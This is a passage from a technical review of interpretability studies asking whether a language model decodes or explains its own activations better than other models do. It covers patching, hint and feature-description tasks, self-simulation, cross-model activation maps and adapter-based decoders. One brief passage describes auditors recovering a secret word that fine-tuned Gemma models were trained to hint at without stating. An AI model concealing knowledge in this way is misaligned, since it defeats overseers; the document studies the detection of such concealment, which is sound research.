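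The hint scores also depend heavily on the details of the experiment. Another version of the paper, in which Llama's hint was simply "Hint: B", reports 62.7 for Qwen on itself, 14.6 for Llama on Qwen, 18.2 for Llama on itself and 33.1 for Qwen on Llama. Here Qwen predicts Llama much better than Llama's own copy does. The crossed formula gives 16.6 points, almost the same as before, but the agreement means little because Llama had hardly learned the task and the formula is unreliable near the bottom of the scale, as it is near the top. Llama's copy scored below the untrained model (21.0) and named the right letter 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among four options.

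Nor does the advantage extend to everyday prompts, where *Would this change your answer?* finds none.

### The copy hardly needs the activation

In the patching task, the natural explanation for the copy's lead would be that it reads v better. Li and colleagues' appendix contains a test of this. They trained further copies without v, giving them only the sentence, the token and the layer numbers. The exact-match scores were:

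| Target | Copy with activation | Copy without activation | Other model with activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 64.0 | 59.9 | 54.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.6 | 45.2 | 41.7 |

Each copy still beats the other model when only the other model is given the activation. Qwen keeps 5.8 points of its 9.9-point lead, and Llama keeps 3.5 of its 6.9 points. That part of the lead can't come from reading the activation.

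The test also limits how much of the 8.4-point self-advantage could come from better reading of v. Removing v lowers the copies' scores by 4.1 and 3.4 points, or about 3.8 on average. Better reading would account for 3.8 points of the advantage if v didn't help the outsiders, and for none if it helped them as much as it helped the copies. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, unless v lowered the outsiders' scores.

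The same limit applies to the cross-decoder's disadvantage of having to learn conversion matrices. Even if a cross-decoder on the patching task had completely failed to convert v, it should have performed about as well as it would have without v. A failure to convert v therefore can't explain the remaining 4.6 points of the self-advantage.

Removing v lowered the share of correctly named answers by only 2.4 points for Qwen and 3.8 for Llama. This is surprising because v is the decoder's only direct evidence about the second sentence. Without it, a decoder can guess that the output will change but has no direct way to know that the other city is Rome. The drop is small partly because the output doesn't change in about half the items, and for these the answer depends only on the first sentence. In others, the patched token is itself an answer option, such as "Italy", so a change to "Italy"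 is a reasonable guess. The copies also seem to have learned to extract only a little from v about the second sentence.

The activation matters somewhat more for the has-changed verdict. With Llama as the target, the copy without v has an F1 of 73.9, almost the same as the crude position-based rule and slightly lower than Qwen with v (75.1).

Li and colleagues also removed the layer numbers or the token from the prompt while keeping v, which changed exact match by at most 1.3 points. They suggest that the decoder can recover this information from v and the sentence, and they trained Llama to do so with 98.7% accuracy. The vector evidently carries usable information, but it doesn't account for most of the copy's lead.

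The same problem affects standard benchmarks for putting activations into words. Barez and colleagues note that decoders can solve these benchmarks without any access to the target model's internals.

### Working out one's own answer

If the copy isn't using the vector, its advantage must come from the text. The decoder is given the same sentence or question as the target, and a copy has almost the same weights as the target, so it can work out what it would answer and report that.

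This matters most when the target is wrong or unsure. Suppose Llama answers "unknown" when prompted for an obscure politician's native language, while Qwen correctly answers "Spanish". If a patch leaves Llama's output unchanged, the correct reply is that it remains "unknown". A copy of Llama already tends to produce that answer, but Qwen tends to produce "Spanish", so it has to learn from the training examples which facts Llama doesn't know.

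This approach can work even better for the copy in the hint task. The copy only has to answer the question itself to predict the answer that would be given without the hint. It can then compare that answer with the hint, and take into account how readily it follows hints, to predict whether the hint matters.

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, call this self-simulation. They count it as privileged access because an outside observer can't recover the simulated response from the prompt. But they point out that the model needs only the ordinary computation that produces an answer, not a representation of its own internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, interprets earlier self-prediction experiments similarly. On that account, a model predicts itself well because it has access to its own learned abstractions, and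 the experiments don't show that it is aware of its own processing.

The scores on the hint task fit this explanation. *Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes three of the original experiment's researchers, reports that the correct replies for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct agree on 53% of the questions. A decoder that ignored the target and perfectly described its own behaviour would therefore score about 53 on the other model. The cross-decoders scored 58.1 and 56.7 after training on more than 12,000 examples of the other model's behaviour. The comparison is rough, because the wording of the hints may have differed between the two studies, but it suggests that the cross-decoders learned fairly little about how the other model differs from them.

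### A follow-up on the hint task

Guo and colleagues asked whether a model's explanations stay accurate as training changes its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its original behaviour and penalised changes to its ordinary answers, which limited those changes but didn't eliminate them.

In the hint task, the trained model's explanations matched its new behaviour on 79% of the questions where that behaviour disagreed with the original label, although no training label had described the new behaviour. This is consistent with the model working out its current answer and reporting it, since a model that had memorised facts about the original Qwen would have given explanations that matched the original label.

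Guo and colleagues tested whether the new behaviour was simply easier to predict by training a fresh copy of the original Qwen on explanations of the changed model. The copy matched 78.5% of the changed model's correct explanations, whereas the changed model itself matched about 88%. This is a demanding comparison, because the copy was nearly identical to the changed model and had trained on labels that described that model.

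They also trained Qwen only on explanations of *Llama's* behaviour, while keeping its ordinary answers close to the original Qwen's. This is nearly the same set-up as the cross-decoder in the hint task. The trained model described its own behaviour correctly on 69% of questions, and its explanations matched its own behaviour better than they matched Llama's. If a decoder trained to explain another model tends to explain itself instead, we should expect low cross-decoding scores.

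The most direct evidence for self-simulation comes from nonsense questions. Guo and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about fictitious things, trained Qwen to give particular answers to them, and trained it to explain the effect of hints only on real questions. Qwen then correctly predicted the effect of hints on 90.5% of the nonsense questions. A version of Qwen that had the same explanation training but had never seen the nonsense questions predicted the first model's behaviour no better than chance. General knowledge can't make up for this, because only the first model learned the answers.

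Finally, they checked whether the model uses the same internal computations to answer a question and to explain the effect of the hint. They took pairs of questions with the same hint, where the hint mattered for only one. They copied activations from one to the other, at one layer and token position at a time, and measured how far each patch moved the output towards that of the source question. The measure was

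(ℓ_patched − ℓ_target) / (ℓ_source − ℓ_target)

where ℓ is the score the model gives to a reply before converting scores to probabilities. It is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if it fully reproduces the source's output. They calculated it once for the answer and once for the explanation. Across positions, the two values had a correlation of 0.89, so patches that changed the answer mostly changed the explanation too.

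Some correlation would appear even if the two computations were separate, because the model reads the same question in both cases and a patch can alter the content of that question. Guo and colleagues trained a comparison model on the same explanations but without the penalty, which helps show how large this effect is. Its correlation was only 0.527. The difference suggests that the first model reuses part of its answering process when it explains.

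The follow-up can't establish what happened in the original experiment, because Li and colleagues' training objective didn't include the penalty. Without it, the follow-up's explanations fitted the original Qwen better than the changed one. Li and colleagues' decoders may still have worked out the original model's answers internally while the decoders' own ordinary answers drifted, but nobody has tested this. The follow-up does show that a model can learn to predict the effects of interventions by simulating itself, and that this gives it an advantage even over a near twin.

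### Separating reading from self-simulation

The follow-up used only tasks about behaviour, so it leaves open how much the copy's ability to read v contributes to patching. Two further decoders would go most of the way: Llama trained on Qwen without the activation, and Qwen trained on Llama without it. Together with the published scores, they would allow the crossed formula to be calculated twice:

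contribution of reading = self-advantage with v − self-advantage without v

Reading would contribute almost nothing if the self-advantage without v were 8 points, and about 3 points if it were 5. Li and colleagues did not report these two decoders, and later work has mostly moved on to predicting behaviour, so nobody seems to have made the comparison.

A stricter test would keep the text the same and change only the vector. For example, the decoder could see "Paris is the capital of" twice, with the same token and layers, once with an activation from the Rome sentence and once with one from a sentence about Madrid. Where the patches change the target's output to "Italy" and "Spain", a decoder has to read the vector to get both right, because the rest of its prompt is identical. If it completed the Paris sentence itself, it would answer "France" both times. If the copy still beat the outsider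 on such pairs, its lead would have to come from how each model uses the vector, although a copy that reads "Rome" could still use its own knowledge to get to "Italy".

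## Is the advantage explained by how similar the two models' activations are?

Similarity between the two models' activations explains most of the advantage in describing features. When Li and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a better starting map from the target's activations to its own, the gap between it and a copy of the target shrank by 84 to 93% on held-out features. The gap shrank by only about half on full activations and activation differences, and it is unclear whether a better map would remove the rest. Similar activations can't explain the copy's lead on the hint task, because no decoder receives an activation in that task.

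### What a perfect map would do

Let h_A(x) be the target's activation on a text x, and h_B(x) the outside model's activation at a corresponding point in the same text. Suppose that one is an exact linear transform of the other:

h_B(x) = W h_A(x) + b

where W is a matrix and b is a fixed vector. Let D_B be a version of B that has learned to describe B's own activations. If a researcher converts the target's activation with W and b before inserting it, the decoder produces

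D_B(W h_A(x) + b) = D_B(h_B(x))

This is the description it would give of B's own activation on the same text. If the correct answer is the same for both models, as it is for a question about the topic of the text, B scores as well on A as on itself, so S(B, A) = S(B, B). If W is invertible, the same argument with the roles reversed gives S(A, B) = S(A, A). The crossed formula then becomes

[S(A, A) + S(B, B) − S(A, A) − S(B, B)] / 2 = 0

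One model may still decode better overall, but neither gains an advantage from decoding its own activations. The argument also applies to features. When h_B = Wh_A + b, adding a feature v to h_A adds Wv to h_B, so Wv is the feature's counterpart in B. Meng and colleagues use this to convert features from one Gemma model to another.

In practice the relation is inexact, and the researcher has only an estimate of W, written Ŵ. If e(x) is the part of h_B(x) that the best linear map misses, the decoder receives

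Ŵ h_A(x) + b = h_B(x) − e(x) + (Ŵ − W) h_A(x)

More data improves Ŵ and shrinks the last term, but e(x) remains. A cross-decoder could therefore do worse than the copy however many examples it gets, even if the copy has no self-knowledge. If Qwen's gap levelled off above zero as examples were added, the cause could be self-knowledge in the copy or a slightly nonlinear relation between the two models.

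Which features the error affects matters more than how large the error is. A map that recovers 99% of the variation in a model's activations could still completely lose a feature that accounts for 0.1% of that variation.

### The cost of learning the map

Converting Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096-number vectors into Llama-3.1-70B's 8,192-number vectors takes a matrix with 4,096 × 8,192 entries, or about 33.6 million. With a separate matrix for each of the 31 layers in the feature experiment, the total is about 1.04 billion entries. The copy needs no matrix. Pepper and colleagues got good descriptions from a frozen model by training only 4,097 numbers.

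How hard it is to learn the matrix's 33.6 million entries depends on the data. If a researcher runs both models on the same text, each token position gives a pair of activations, and each pair gives 8,192 equations. If the relation were exactly linear, 4,096 sufficiently varied positions would determine the matrix, and a few pages of text contain that many. Real relations are noisy, so the researcher needs more text, but ordinary text is easy to get.

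A feature label, by contrast, is a phrase of a few words. It provides little information about any particular entry of the matrix, and it costs money to obtain. A cross-decoder's map is therefore expensive to learn from labels alone. Qwen3-8B had to learn its map this way, which may be why it needed so many more labels than the copy.

### Similar models decode better, but the evidence is thin

Li and colleagues themselves propose that a decoder does better when its activations resemble the target's. They measured the resemblance in two ways. The simpler one takes the dot product of the two models' activations at the same layer and token position, and averages it over many texts:

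s = average over x, ℓ, t of ⟨h^B_{ℓ,t}(x), h^A_{ℓ,t}(x)⟩

They report it as a percentage, so they presumably divided by the vectors' lengths. The other measure uses the target's SAE features. For each feature v, they took the texts that activate it most, computed its strength at every token in both models, and correlated the two series. A high correlation means the same direction responds to the same words in both models.

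| Compared with Llama-3.1-8B | Feature-pattern similarity | Dot-product similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 93.7% | 96.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 88.6% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after a fitted projection | 54.3% | 21.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues plot these figures against the decoding scores and conclude that the two generally rise together. Calculated from their published numbers, the correlation between feature-pattern similarity and decoding score is about 0.99 for three of the four scores. It is 0.66 for the simulator's score on held-out features, where the 70B model does better than expected from its similarity.

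The correlation of 0.99 is based on only four models, three of them from the Llama family. The similarity figure for the fourth, Qwen, doesn't measure the same thing as the others. According to the table's caption, the dot products come directly from the two models' activations, and a projection appears only in the 70B row. Qwen's activations can be compared directly because they also have 4,096 numbers, but nothing makes the 50th number in a Qwen activation correspond to the 50th number in a Llama activation.

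Suppose one model represents a word as (3, 1) and another as (−1, 3). Their dot product is −3 + 3 = 0, so the similarity is 0%. Yet if the second model's vectors are always the first model's rotated by 90 degrees, the two contain the same information, and a 2-by-2 matrix converts one into the other without loss. Qwen's 0.1% similarity is what we'd expect from any two separately trained models, whether or not they share content. Qwen and Llama also split text into tokens differently, so the same position number can refer to different words.

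The figure therefore shows that Qwen uses a different coordinate system. It doesn't show how well Qwen could decode Llama's activations after conversion, which is what Qwen's decoding scores measure. Putting Qwen on the same scale as the 70B model would require fitting a projection for Qwen first.

### Why Llama-3-8B ties with the copy

The similarity figures better explain the result for Llama-3-8B, which described the target's features as well as the target's own copy did. Separately trained models would be very unlikely to reach 97% similarity without any conversion, which strongly suggests that Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share part of their training. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' statement that Llama-3.1-8B gained its ability to process longer texts through continued pre-training. Llama-3-8B is probably more like an earlier version of the target than an independent model.

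The tie rules out any large benefit from being a copy of the target rather than a close relative. Given the standard errors, the copy could be ahead by at most about 2 points on the judge's score. But the tie doesn't show that matching activations caused both models' lead over Qwen. Llama-3-8B is so closely related to the target that it also shares nearly all of the target's knowledge of the world, and it might well share any knowledge the target has of its own features.

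The instruction-tuned Llama is less similar to the target than Llama-3-8B is, and its simulator scores are slightly lower, as the similarity account predicts. But the instruction-tuned Gemma beat the copy of its base model, contrary to that account, so similarity evidently isn't the only factor, even among closely related models.

### Changing only the map

The closest thing to a causal test uses Llama-3.1-70B. Li and colleagues trained it twice on the same labels. In one run, the matrices that convert the target's vectors started with random values. In the other, they first fitted each matrix Π_ℓ to ordinary web text by minimising

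‖h^B_{ℓ,t} − Π_ℓ h^A_{ℓ,t}‖

which is the distance between the 70B model's activation and the converted activation of the target. This fitting used no labels. The 70B model has the same knowledge and general skill in both runs, so any difference comes from the map.

The fairest comparison is with the copy that Li and colleagues trained with LoRA, because they used LoRA for the 70B model too.

| Decoder | Held-out features (judge) | Held-out features (simulator) | Full activations | Activation differences |
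|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, random start | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| 70B, fitted start | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copy of the target | 76.0 | 45.6 | 50.6 | 34.0 |
| Share of the gap closed | 84% | 93% | 56% | 39% |

This is good evidence that most of the 70B model's shortfall on held-out features came from a poor map between the two models' activations. If the copy's advantage came from self-knowledge, fitting a matrix to unlabelled web text should not have helped the 70B model so much.

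The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of a good start, though. The matrices, like the rest of the 70B model, received only low-rank updates, according to a footnote. LoRA can change a matrix in only a limited number of directions, so a random matrix stays mostly random. The run with a random start therefore had little chance of learning a good map. Qwen, whose matrices could change freely, scored higher than this run on every measure despite being much smaller.

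One possible explanation for the remaining gaps, 17 points on full activations and 13 on differences, is that the fitted map was still poor, as the similarity of 21.5% after conversion suggests. The choice of layers may have contributed. The formula pairs layer ℓ of the target with layer ℓ of the decoder, which, taken literally, matches the last of the target's 32 layers with layer 32 of the 70B model's 80. Meng and colleagues instead paired layers at the same relative depth. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026) describes fixing one pair in advance as the usual practice, and instead learns how several layers of one model correspond to several layers of another.

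Another explanation is that no linear map can accurately translate one model's activations into another's. Whether this is true depends on how much different models' activations have in common.

### How much content do different models share?

The best evidence on this comes from *SharedSAE*, in which Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters each: Qwen3, Llama-3.2, OLMo-2 and Gemma-3. Each model has its own encoder, which turns an activation into strengths for 32,768 shared features, and its own decoder, which turns these strengths back into an activation. The autoencoder is trained so that each model's strengths can rebuild the other models' activations as well as its own. Because the models split text into tokens differently, the researchers grouped tokens into short stretches that covered the same text in all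 four.

They measured how well one model's activations could be rebuilt from another's by the fraction of variance explained,

1 − Σ‖h − ĥ‖² / Σ‖h − h̄‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

A linear map fitted on 1.7 million token positions scored 0.61 on average over the 12 ordered pairs of models. The shared features scored 0.73 and did better on every pair. So most of the variation in one model's activations can be predicted from another's, but a linear map misses nearly two fifths of it. Some of what the map misses is also shared between models, since the shared features recover part of it. They can do this because their encoders are nonlinear, setting negative strengths to zero and keeping only 128 features at a time.

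The true advantage of the shared features may be smaller than 0.12, because Ognev and colleagues rescaled each set of strengths when converting between models, using information from the activation they were trying to rebuild. The linear map didn't have this information. In an earlier version of the experiment, using a fixed scale instead lowered the score from 0.60 to 0.55. A similar drop here would remove about half of the advantage.

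A further test avoids this problem and is closer to what a decoder needs. The researchers replaced one model's activations at a late layer with activations rebuilt from another model's features, using a fixed scale. They then scored how well the model still predicted the next word, with 0 for inserting the average activation and 1 for the model's normal performance. The average score was 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 when the activations were rebuilt from the model's own features. Nearly everything these models need at that layer to predict the next word can therefore be recovered from a different model's activations.

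This makes it very likely that the 0.1% figure understates how much Qwen and Llama have in common. Two of the four models here are smaller relatives of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

The models differ more in how a feature affects their output than in which texts activate it. Ognev and colleagues scored each feature on its effect on the output, and the scores had an average correlation of only 0.48 between models. Another model may therefore be at a smaller disadvantage in describing which texts activate a feature than in predicting the feature's effects. Most feature labels, including those in the Llama experiment, describe the texts that activate the feature.

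### When a close match isn't enough

Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, found that transferred activations can closely resemble the receiving model's own and still be useless to it. They fitted a linear map from the 160-million-parameter version of Pythia, a family of small open models, to the 410-million-parameter version. The converted activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the larger model's own, and the map explained about 88% of the variance.

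Both models then read the same 396 questions, each of which required combining several facts. When Zhang and Xin replaced the larger model's activations at one layer with the converted ones, the share of its replies that contained the right answer fell from 8.8% to 0.3%. The converted vectors were too short, averaging 0.85 in length instead of 69, but correcting this raised the share only to 0.8%. Inserting the larger model's own activations in the same way didn't lower the share, so the insertion procedure didn't cause the drop.

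They also tried adding a little of the converted activation to the larger model's own. This gave 9.3%, which isn't clearly different from 8.8%. We can't conclude much from this, because the larger model had already read the whole question and the smaller one probably had nothing useful to add. Letting the smaller model pass on its information as text didn't help either.

The failed replacement is more informative, but it is a harder test of the map than decoding is. The larger model had to continue its computation from converted activations without having trained on them. A decoder only has to describe converted activations, and it trains on them, so it can learn to compensate for some of their errors. The experiment therefore shows that a high average similarity isn't enough to establish that a map works, but it doesn't show that cross-decoding must fail.

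*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports a milder case, in which probes (simple classifiers that take an activation as input) predicted which steps in a model's reasoning are important. Probes trained on one model were less accurate on another model's activations, even after a linear conversion that produced high cosine similarity between the two models' activations. The two models may represent importance differently, or the conversion may not have preserved the directions the probes rely on.

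If the advantage comes from small errors in mapping one model's activations to the other's, those errors should affect details more than the general topic. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), which trains one decoder to read several models, finds this pattern. Self-decoding is almost always better at retrieving specific facts, while a decoder built from a different model sometimes matches it on the gist of a text. The pattern could also arise because a copy of the model being read knows the same facts.

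### Decoders for fine-tuned models

An auditor often has a decoder for a well-known model and wants to examine a fine-tuned version of that model. The decoder also started as a copy of the original model, so its activations should be similar to the fine-tuned version's, even though it isn't a copy of that version. Karvonen and colleagues used all their activation oracles this way, training each one only on activations from an original model and then applying it, unchanged, to fine-tuned versions.

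One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time from activations on prompts that didn't contain it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals.

In another test, the target models had learned invented facts about 100 fictional people. The oracle received activations from a sentence such as "My name is Maria Silva" and had to name the person's favourite food. On the open models, it answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with about 5% for an untrained decoder. On Claude Haiku 3.5, it answered 35% correctly. The oracle had never seen these facts, so it must have got the extra correct answers from the activations.

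These results show that a decoder can still work after at least a small change in the target model. They don't show whether the change lowers its performance, because Karvonen and colleagues didn't train a decoder from any of the fine-tuned models for comparison. Such a decoder would itself have learned the invented facts and might score much higher. The open models produced the facts more than 80% of the time when prompted directly, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

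The fine-tuning was also narrow, changing the model less broadly than ordinary instruction tuning does. But the instruction-tuned Llama still decoded its base model's activations nearly as well as the copy did. Reusing the parent's decoder seems like a sensible default for an auditor, and a new decoder seems worth trying if the fine-tuning was extensive.

### Does the advantage simply follow from the architecture?

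Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that such results are expected. A model computes in its own representational space by construction, whereas another model needs an extra alignment step before it can explain the first model's activations. They therefore see the self-advantage as a consequence of the architecture, not as evidence of a separate introspective process.

The objection is more accurate when stated in terms of related weights rather than shared architecture. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B are both transformers with vectors of the same size, but their activations aren't interchangeable. The copy has the target's coordinate system because it has the target's weights, and Llama-3-8B has nearly the same system because its weights are closely related. Stated this way, the objection fits the feature experiments well. It predicts that a closely related model will do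 as well as the copy, and that an unrelated model will improve when it gets a better map.

The similarity between the two models' activations explains less of the advantage in predicting the effects of interventions. Most of that advantage probably comes from the copy's ability to work out its own answer.

Li and colleagues might accept much of the objection. Their hypothesis is only that a model explains itself more accurately than other models do, whatever the mechanism. In the appendix with the similarity figures, they present activation alignment as a way of "quantifying privileged access". The disagreement is therefore largely about what to call the result. Li and colleagues treat alignment as part of privileged access, while Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel treat it as a reason not to infer introspection.

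A copy gives far better descriptions than Qwen when labels are scarce, so an auditor with a small budget can benefit from using one without first deciding whether the advantage comes from introspection.

Why the copy has an advantage affects what an auditor should build. If the copy does better because it needs no translation, a decoder made from a parent or close sibling should do almost as well, and for an unrelated model the auditor can learn much of the mapping from unlabelled text. If the advantage comes from self-knowledge, every new model needs its own decoder. For describing features, the evidence favours sharing a decoder among close relatives. Whether sharing also works for unrelated models depends on how good a mapping the auditor can train.

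## Can another model catch up when it is given a trained adapter?

An outside model with a large trained adapter can decode a target model's activations almost as well as a copy of the target can, at least on questions about the text the target was reading. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (UAV), a system from May 2026, Qwen3-4B answered such questions from Llama-3.1-8B's activations almost as well as a copy of Llama did, and Qwen3-14B answered them at least as well. Li and colleagues found a far larger gap on full activations, where Qwen3-8B got less than half the copy's score. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the decoder had to do different things in the two experiments.

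### Early attempts within one family

In early 2024, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried cross-decoding within model families, inserting activations from Vicuna 7B into Vicuna 13B and from Pythia 6.9B into Pythia 12B. They left the decoders untrained and fitted a linear map on ordinary text to translate activations between the models, as Li and colleagues later did for Llama-3.1-70B.

In the first test, the larger model had to predict the word the smaller one was about to produce. At the best combinations of layers, its top prediction was right about 70% of the time for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia. It was most accurate when the activation went into one of its early layers.

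The second test compared models' short descriptions of 200 well-known and 200 obscure named things with Wikipedia's descriptions. Vicuna 13B generally described the 7B model's activations better than the 7B model did. The larger Pythia did not describe the smaller one's activations better, but the smaller Pythia was also the better describer when each model read its own activations. In both families, the decoder's skill at describing seems to have mattered more than whether it was the same model as the target. However, the larger Vicuna may have done better because it has more knowledge about the things being described. Models from the same family are also an easy case for a linear map.

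### From one activation to 64 soft tokens

UAV connects a target to a decoder from a different family. In the default setup, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reads a text of at most 64 tokens, and the researchers record one activation, a vector of 4,096 numbers, at layer 27. Qwen3-4B must then answer a question about the text without seeing it.

The adapter turns the activation into 64 soft tokens. A soft token is a vector that goes into the prompt where a word's vector would go, but it doesn't have to correspond to any word. First, a matrix converts the activation into eight vectors c₁, …, c₈ of 2,560 numbers each, the vector size of Qwen3-4B. The adapter also has 64 learned query vectors, which start out the same for every input. Each query q collects information from the eight vectors through attention:

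q′ = q + O Σ_j a_j V c_j, where a_j is proportional to exp(Qq · Kc_j / √d)

Here Q, K, V and O are learned matrices, d is the dimension of the vectors in the dot product, and the weights a_j add up to 1. The formula leaves out normalisation and the division into eight attention heads. The adapter applies this attention step twice, each time followed by a small feed-forward network. The 64 resulting vectors are the soft tokens.

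The whole adapter serves a single layer of the target and has about 241 million parameters, about 14 times as many as each matrix that converted vectors for Qwen3-8B in the feature experiment. The adapter is also nonlinear, so it can in principle correct for differences between two models that no matrix can remove.

Training has two stages. In the first, the decoder stays frozen and only the adapter learns. Its task is to make the decoder reproduce the text t₀, …, t_i up to the position i of the activation, by minimising

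L = −(1/(i+1)) Σ_j log p(t_j | z₁, …, z₆₄, t₀, …, t_{j−1})

where z₁ to z₆₄ are the soft tokens. This stage uses about 357,000 texts and needs no questions or labels. In the second stage, the adapter keeps learning together with a LoRA in the decoder, from about 951,000 pairs of questions and answers. The loss has the same form, with the answer in place of the text and the question added to the prompt. A compressed version of Qwen3-14B wrote the questions and answers from the texts.

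The researchers also tried a variant that takes less compute, called adapter-only transfer. They froze a LoRA that a decoder had learned with one target and trained only a new adapter for the next target.

### A small lead for the copy

For self-decoding, the researchers put a copy of the target through the same two stages with the same kind of adapter. This makes the comparison fairer than the one in the feature experiment, where only the other model had to learn a conversion.

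They scored the answers mainly with two automatic measures. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and the reference share in the same order, not necessarily side by side, and combines the fractions of each text that it covers. For example, the reference "The European Union agreed to open membership talks with Turkey" and the answer "The European Union decided to open formal talks with Turkey" have ten words each and share eight in order, so the score is 0.8. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, so it gives some credit for paraphrase. Both measures are crude. When the correct answer was "Nishinari-ku", a district of Osaka, the wrong answer "the Kita-ku district" still got a ROUGE-L score of 0.33.

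The test set has 1,500 questions. The researchers compared the copy with Qwen3-4B question by question and estimated the uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the questions.

| Target | Measure | Copy's lead over Qwen3-4B | 95% interval | Questions on which the copy scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | ROUGE-L | +0.012 | 0.002 to 0.022 | 53.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BERTScore | +0.010 | 0.000 to 0.020 | 51.5% |
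| Gemma-3-4B | ROUGE-L | +0.004 | −0.006 to 0.015 | 49.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | BERTScore | −0.004 | −0.014 to 0.006 | 48.6% |

The copy of Llama has a small lead, and the copy of Gemma has none that the test could detect. The intervals don't account for differences between training runs, but these are probably small, because five runs of one setting with different random seeds ended with validation losses between 1.841 and 1.844.

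Llama's lead may come from its size rather than from a self-advantage. The copy of Llama has twice as many parameters as Qwen3-4B, and the lead disappears for Gemma, whose copy is about the same size as Qwen3-4B. Testing a Llama decoder on Qwen's activations would help separate self-advantage from general skill, but all the reported cross-decoders are Qwen models. Qwen3-4B scored lower on its own activations (0.254 on ROUGE-L) than on those of Llama, two Gemma models and the 34-billion-parameter Yi-1.5 (0.266 to 0.299). This is weak evidence against a self-advantage, because Qwen's self-decoding run used older settings and a smaller LoRA.

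The training method mattered more than the choice of decoder. When Qwen3-4B decoded its own activations, UAV scored 0.056 higher on ROUGE-L and 0.110 higher on BERTScore than the activation-oracle method of Karvonen and colleagues. On Llama's activations, Qwen3-4B with an adapter had about the same ROUGE-L score as a copy of Llama trained as an activation oracle (0.274 against 0.273).

The copy's lead is concentrated in questions about specific facts. With Llama as the target, the scores were:

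| Source of the texts | Questions | Copy (ROUGE-L, BERTScore) | Qwen3-4B (ROUGE-L, BERTScore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, film reviews and tweets | 500 | 0.286, 0.356 | 0.289, 0.353 |
| Wikipedia | 700 | 0.295, 0.421 | 0.265, 0.402 |
| Scientific abstracts, chatbot requests and other short texts | 300 | 0.264, 0.317 | 0.270, 0.319 |

The Wikipedia questions ask for facts such as a person's profession or a film's director, and they account for the copy's whole lead on ROUGE-L. The researchers call the other two groups classification and gist, but only 78 of the 300 gist questions ask for a summary, so the tie on that group is weak evidence about summarising. Gemma-3-12B also did clearly better than Qwen3-4B at retrieving facts from its own activations, while results on the other two groups were mixed across targets. Either small translation errors or the copy's own knowledge of the facts could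 produce this pattern.

### Larger decoders close the gap

The researchers also varied the size of the outside decoder, giving it Llama's layer-27 activations as input. Token F1 measures word overlap regardless of order, and chrF measures overlap in short sequences of letters and words.

| Decoder | Token F1 | ROUGE-L | chrF | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.248 | 0.323 |
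| Qwen3-4B | 0.284 | 0.274 | 0.281 | 0.369 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.294 | 0.283 | 0.291 | 0.368 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.309 | 0.296 | 0.300 | 0.388 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (the copy) | 0.297 | 0.286 | 0.290 | 0.379 |

The copy's scores come from a separate experiment, but the comparison seems sound. Layer 27 is the default for Llama, and Qwen3-4B has identical scores in both experiments, which indicates that the test questions were the same.

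Qwen3-14B leads the copy by 0.010 on ROUGE-L and 0.009 on BERTScore. The researchers report no question-by-question test of this difference, but in the test against Qwen3-4B, the intervals extended about 0.010 to either side. If they are as wide here, Qwen3-14B's lead is at the edge of what the choice of questions could produce by chance. It would be safer to conclude that Qwen3-14B matches the copy than that it beats it.

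The comparison may also favour the Qwen decoders, because a version of Qwen3-14B wrote the reference answers and word-overlap measures give higher scores to answers phrased like the reference. The effect may be slight, since the copy of Llama trained on the same answers and could learn their style.

Qwen3-8B is the fairest comparison to the copy in size. It scores 0.003 lower than the copy on ROUGE-L and 0.011 lower on BERTScore, and the same or nearly the same on the other two measures. It scores higher than Qwen3-4B on three of the four measures, although the accompanying text describes it as worse on all four.

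For questions of this kind, an outsider can make up for not being a copy. This counts against Li and colleagues' hypothesis, which sets no limit on the outsider's size. It matters less for definitions of privileged access that give both models equal computation, because the only decoder that scored higher than the copy on every measure is almost twice as large. A larger decoder probably helps only if its map from the target's activations is good enough. Llama-3.1-70B's map was poor in the feature experiment, and its size wasn't enough to compensate.

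### How much comes from the activation?

A decoder can often guess a plausible answer from the question alone. To measure this, the researchers removed or scrambled parts of the system. Qwen3-4B with no training did poorly, particularly on facts, and soft tokens from a random adapter didn't help. The trained LoRA without the adapter's output did much better on the classification group but stayed weak on facts and gist. On those two groups, the full system also beat a version trained on randomly mismatched pairs of activations and answers.

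A decoder can learn to answer many of the classification questions without reading the activation well, so a tie between the copy and the outsider on those questions is weak evidence that the two read activations equally well. The copy leads on the fact questions, which are a better test.

The answers were poor in absolute terms. Two judge models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, saw the source text and rated 50 answers of each kind from 0 to 5, once for topic and once for factual detail. The answers apparently came from Qwen3-4B reading its own activations.

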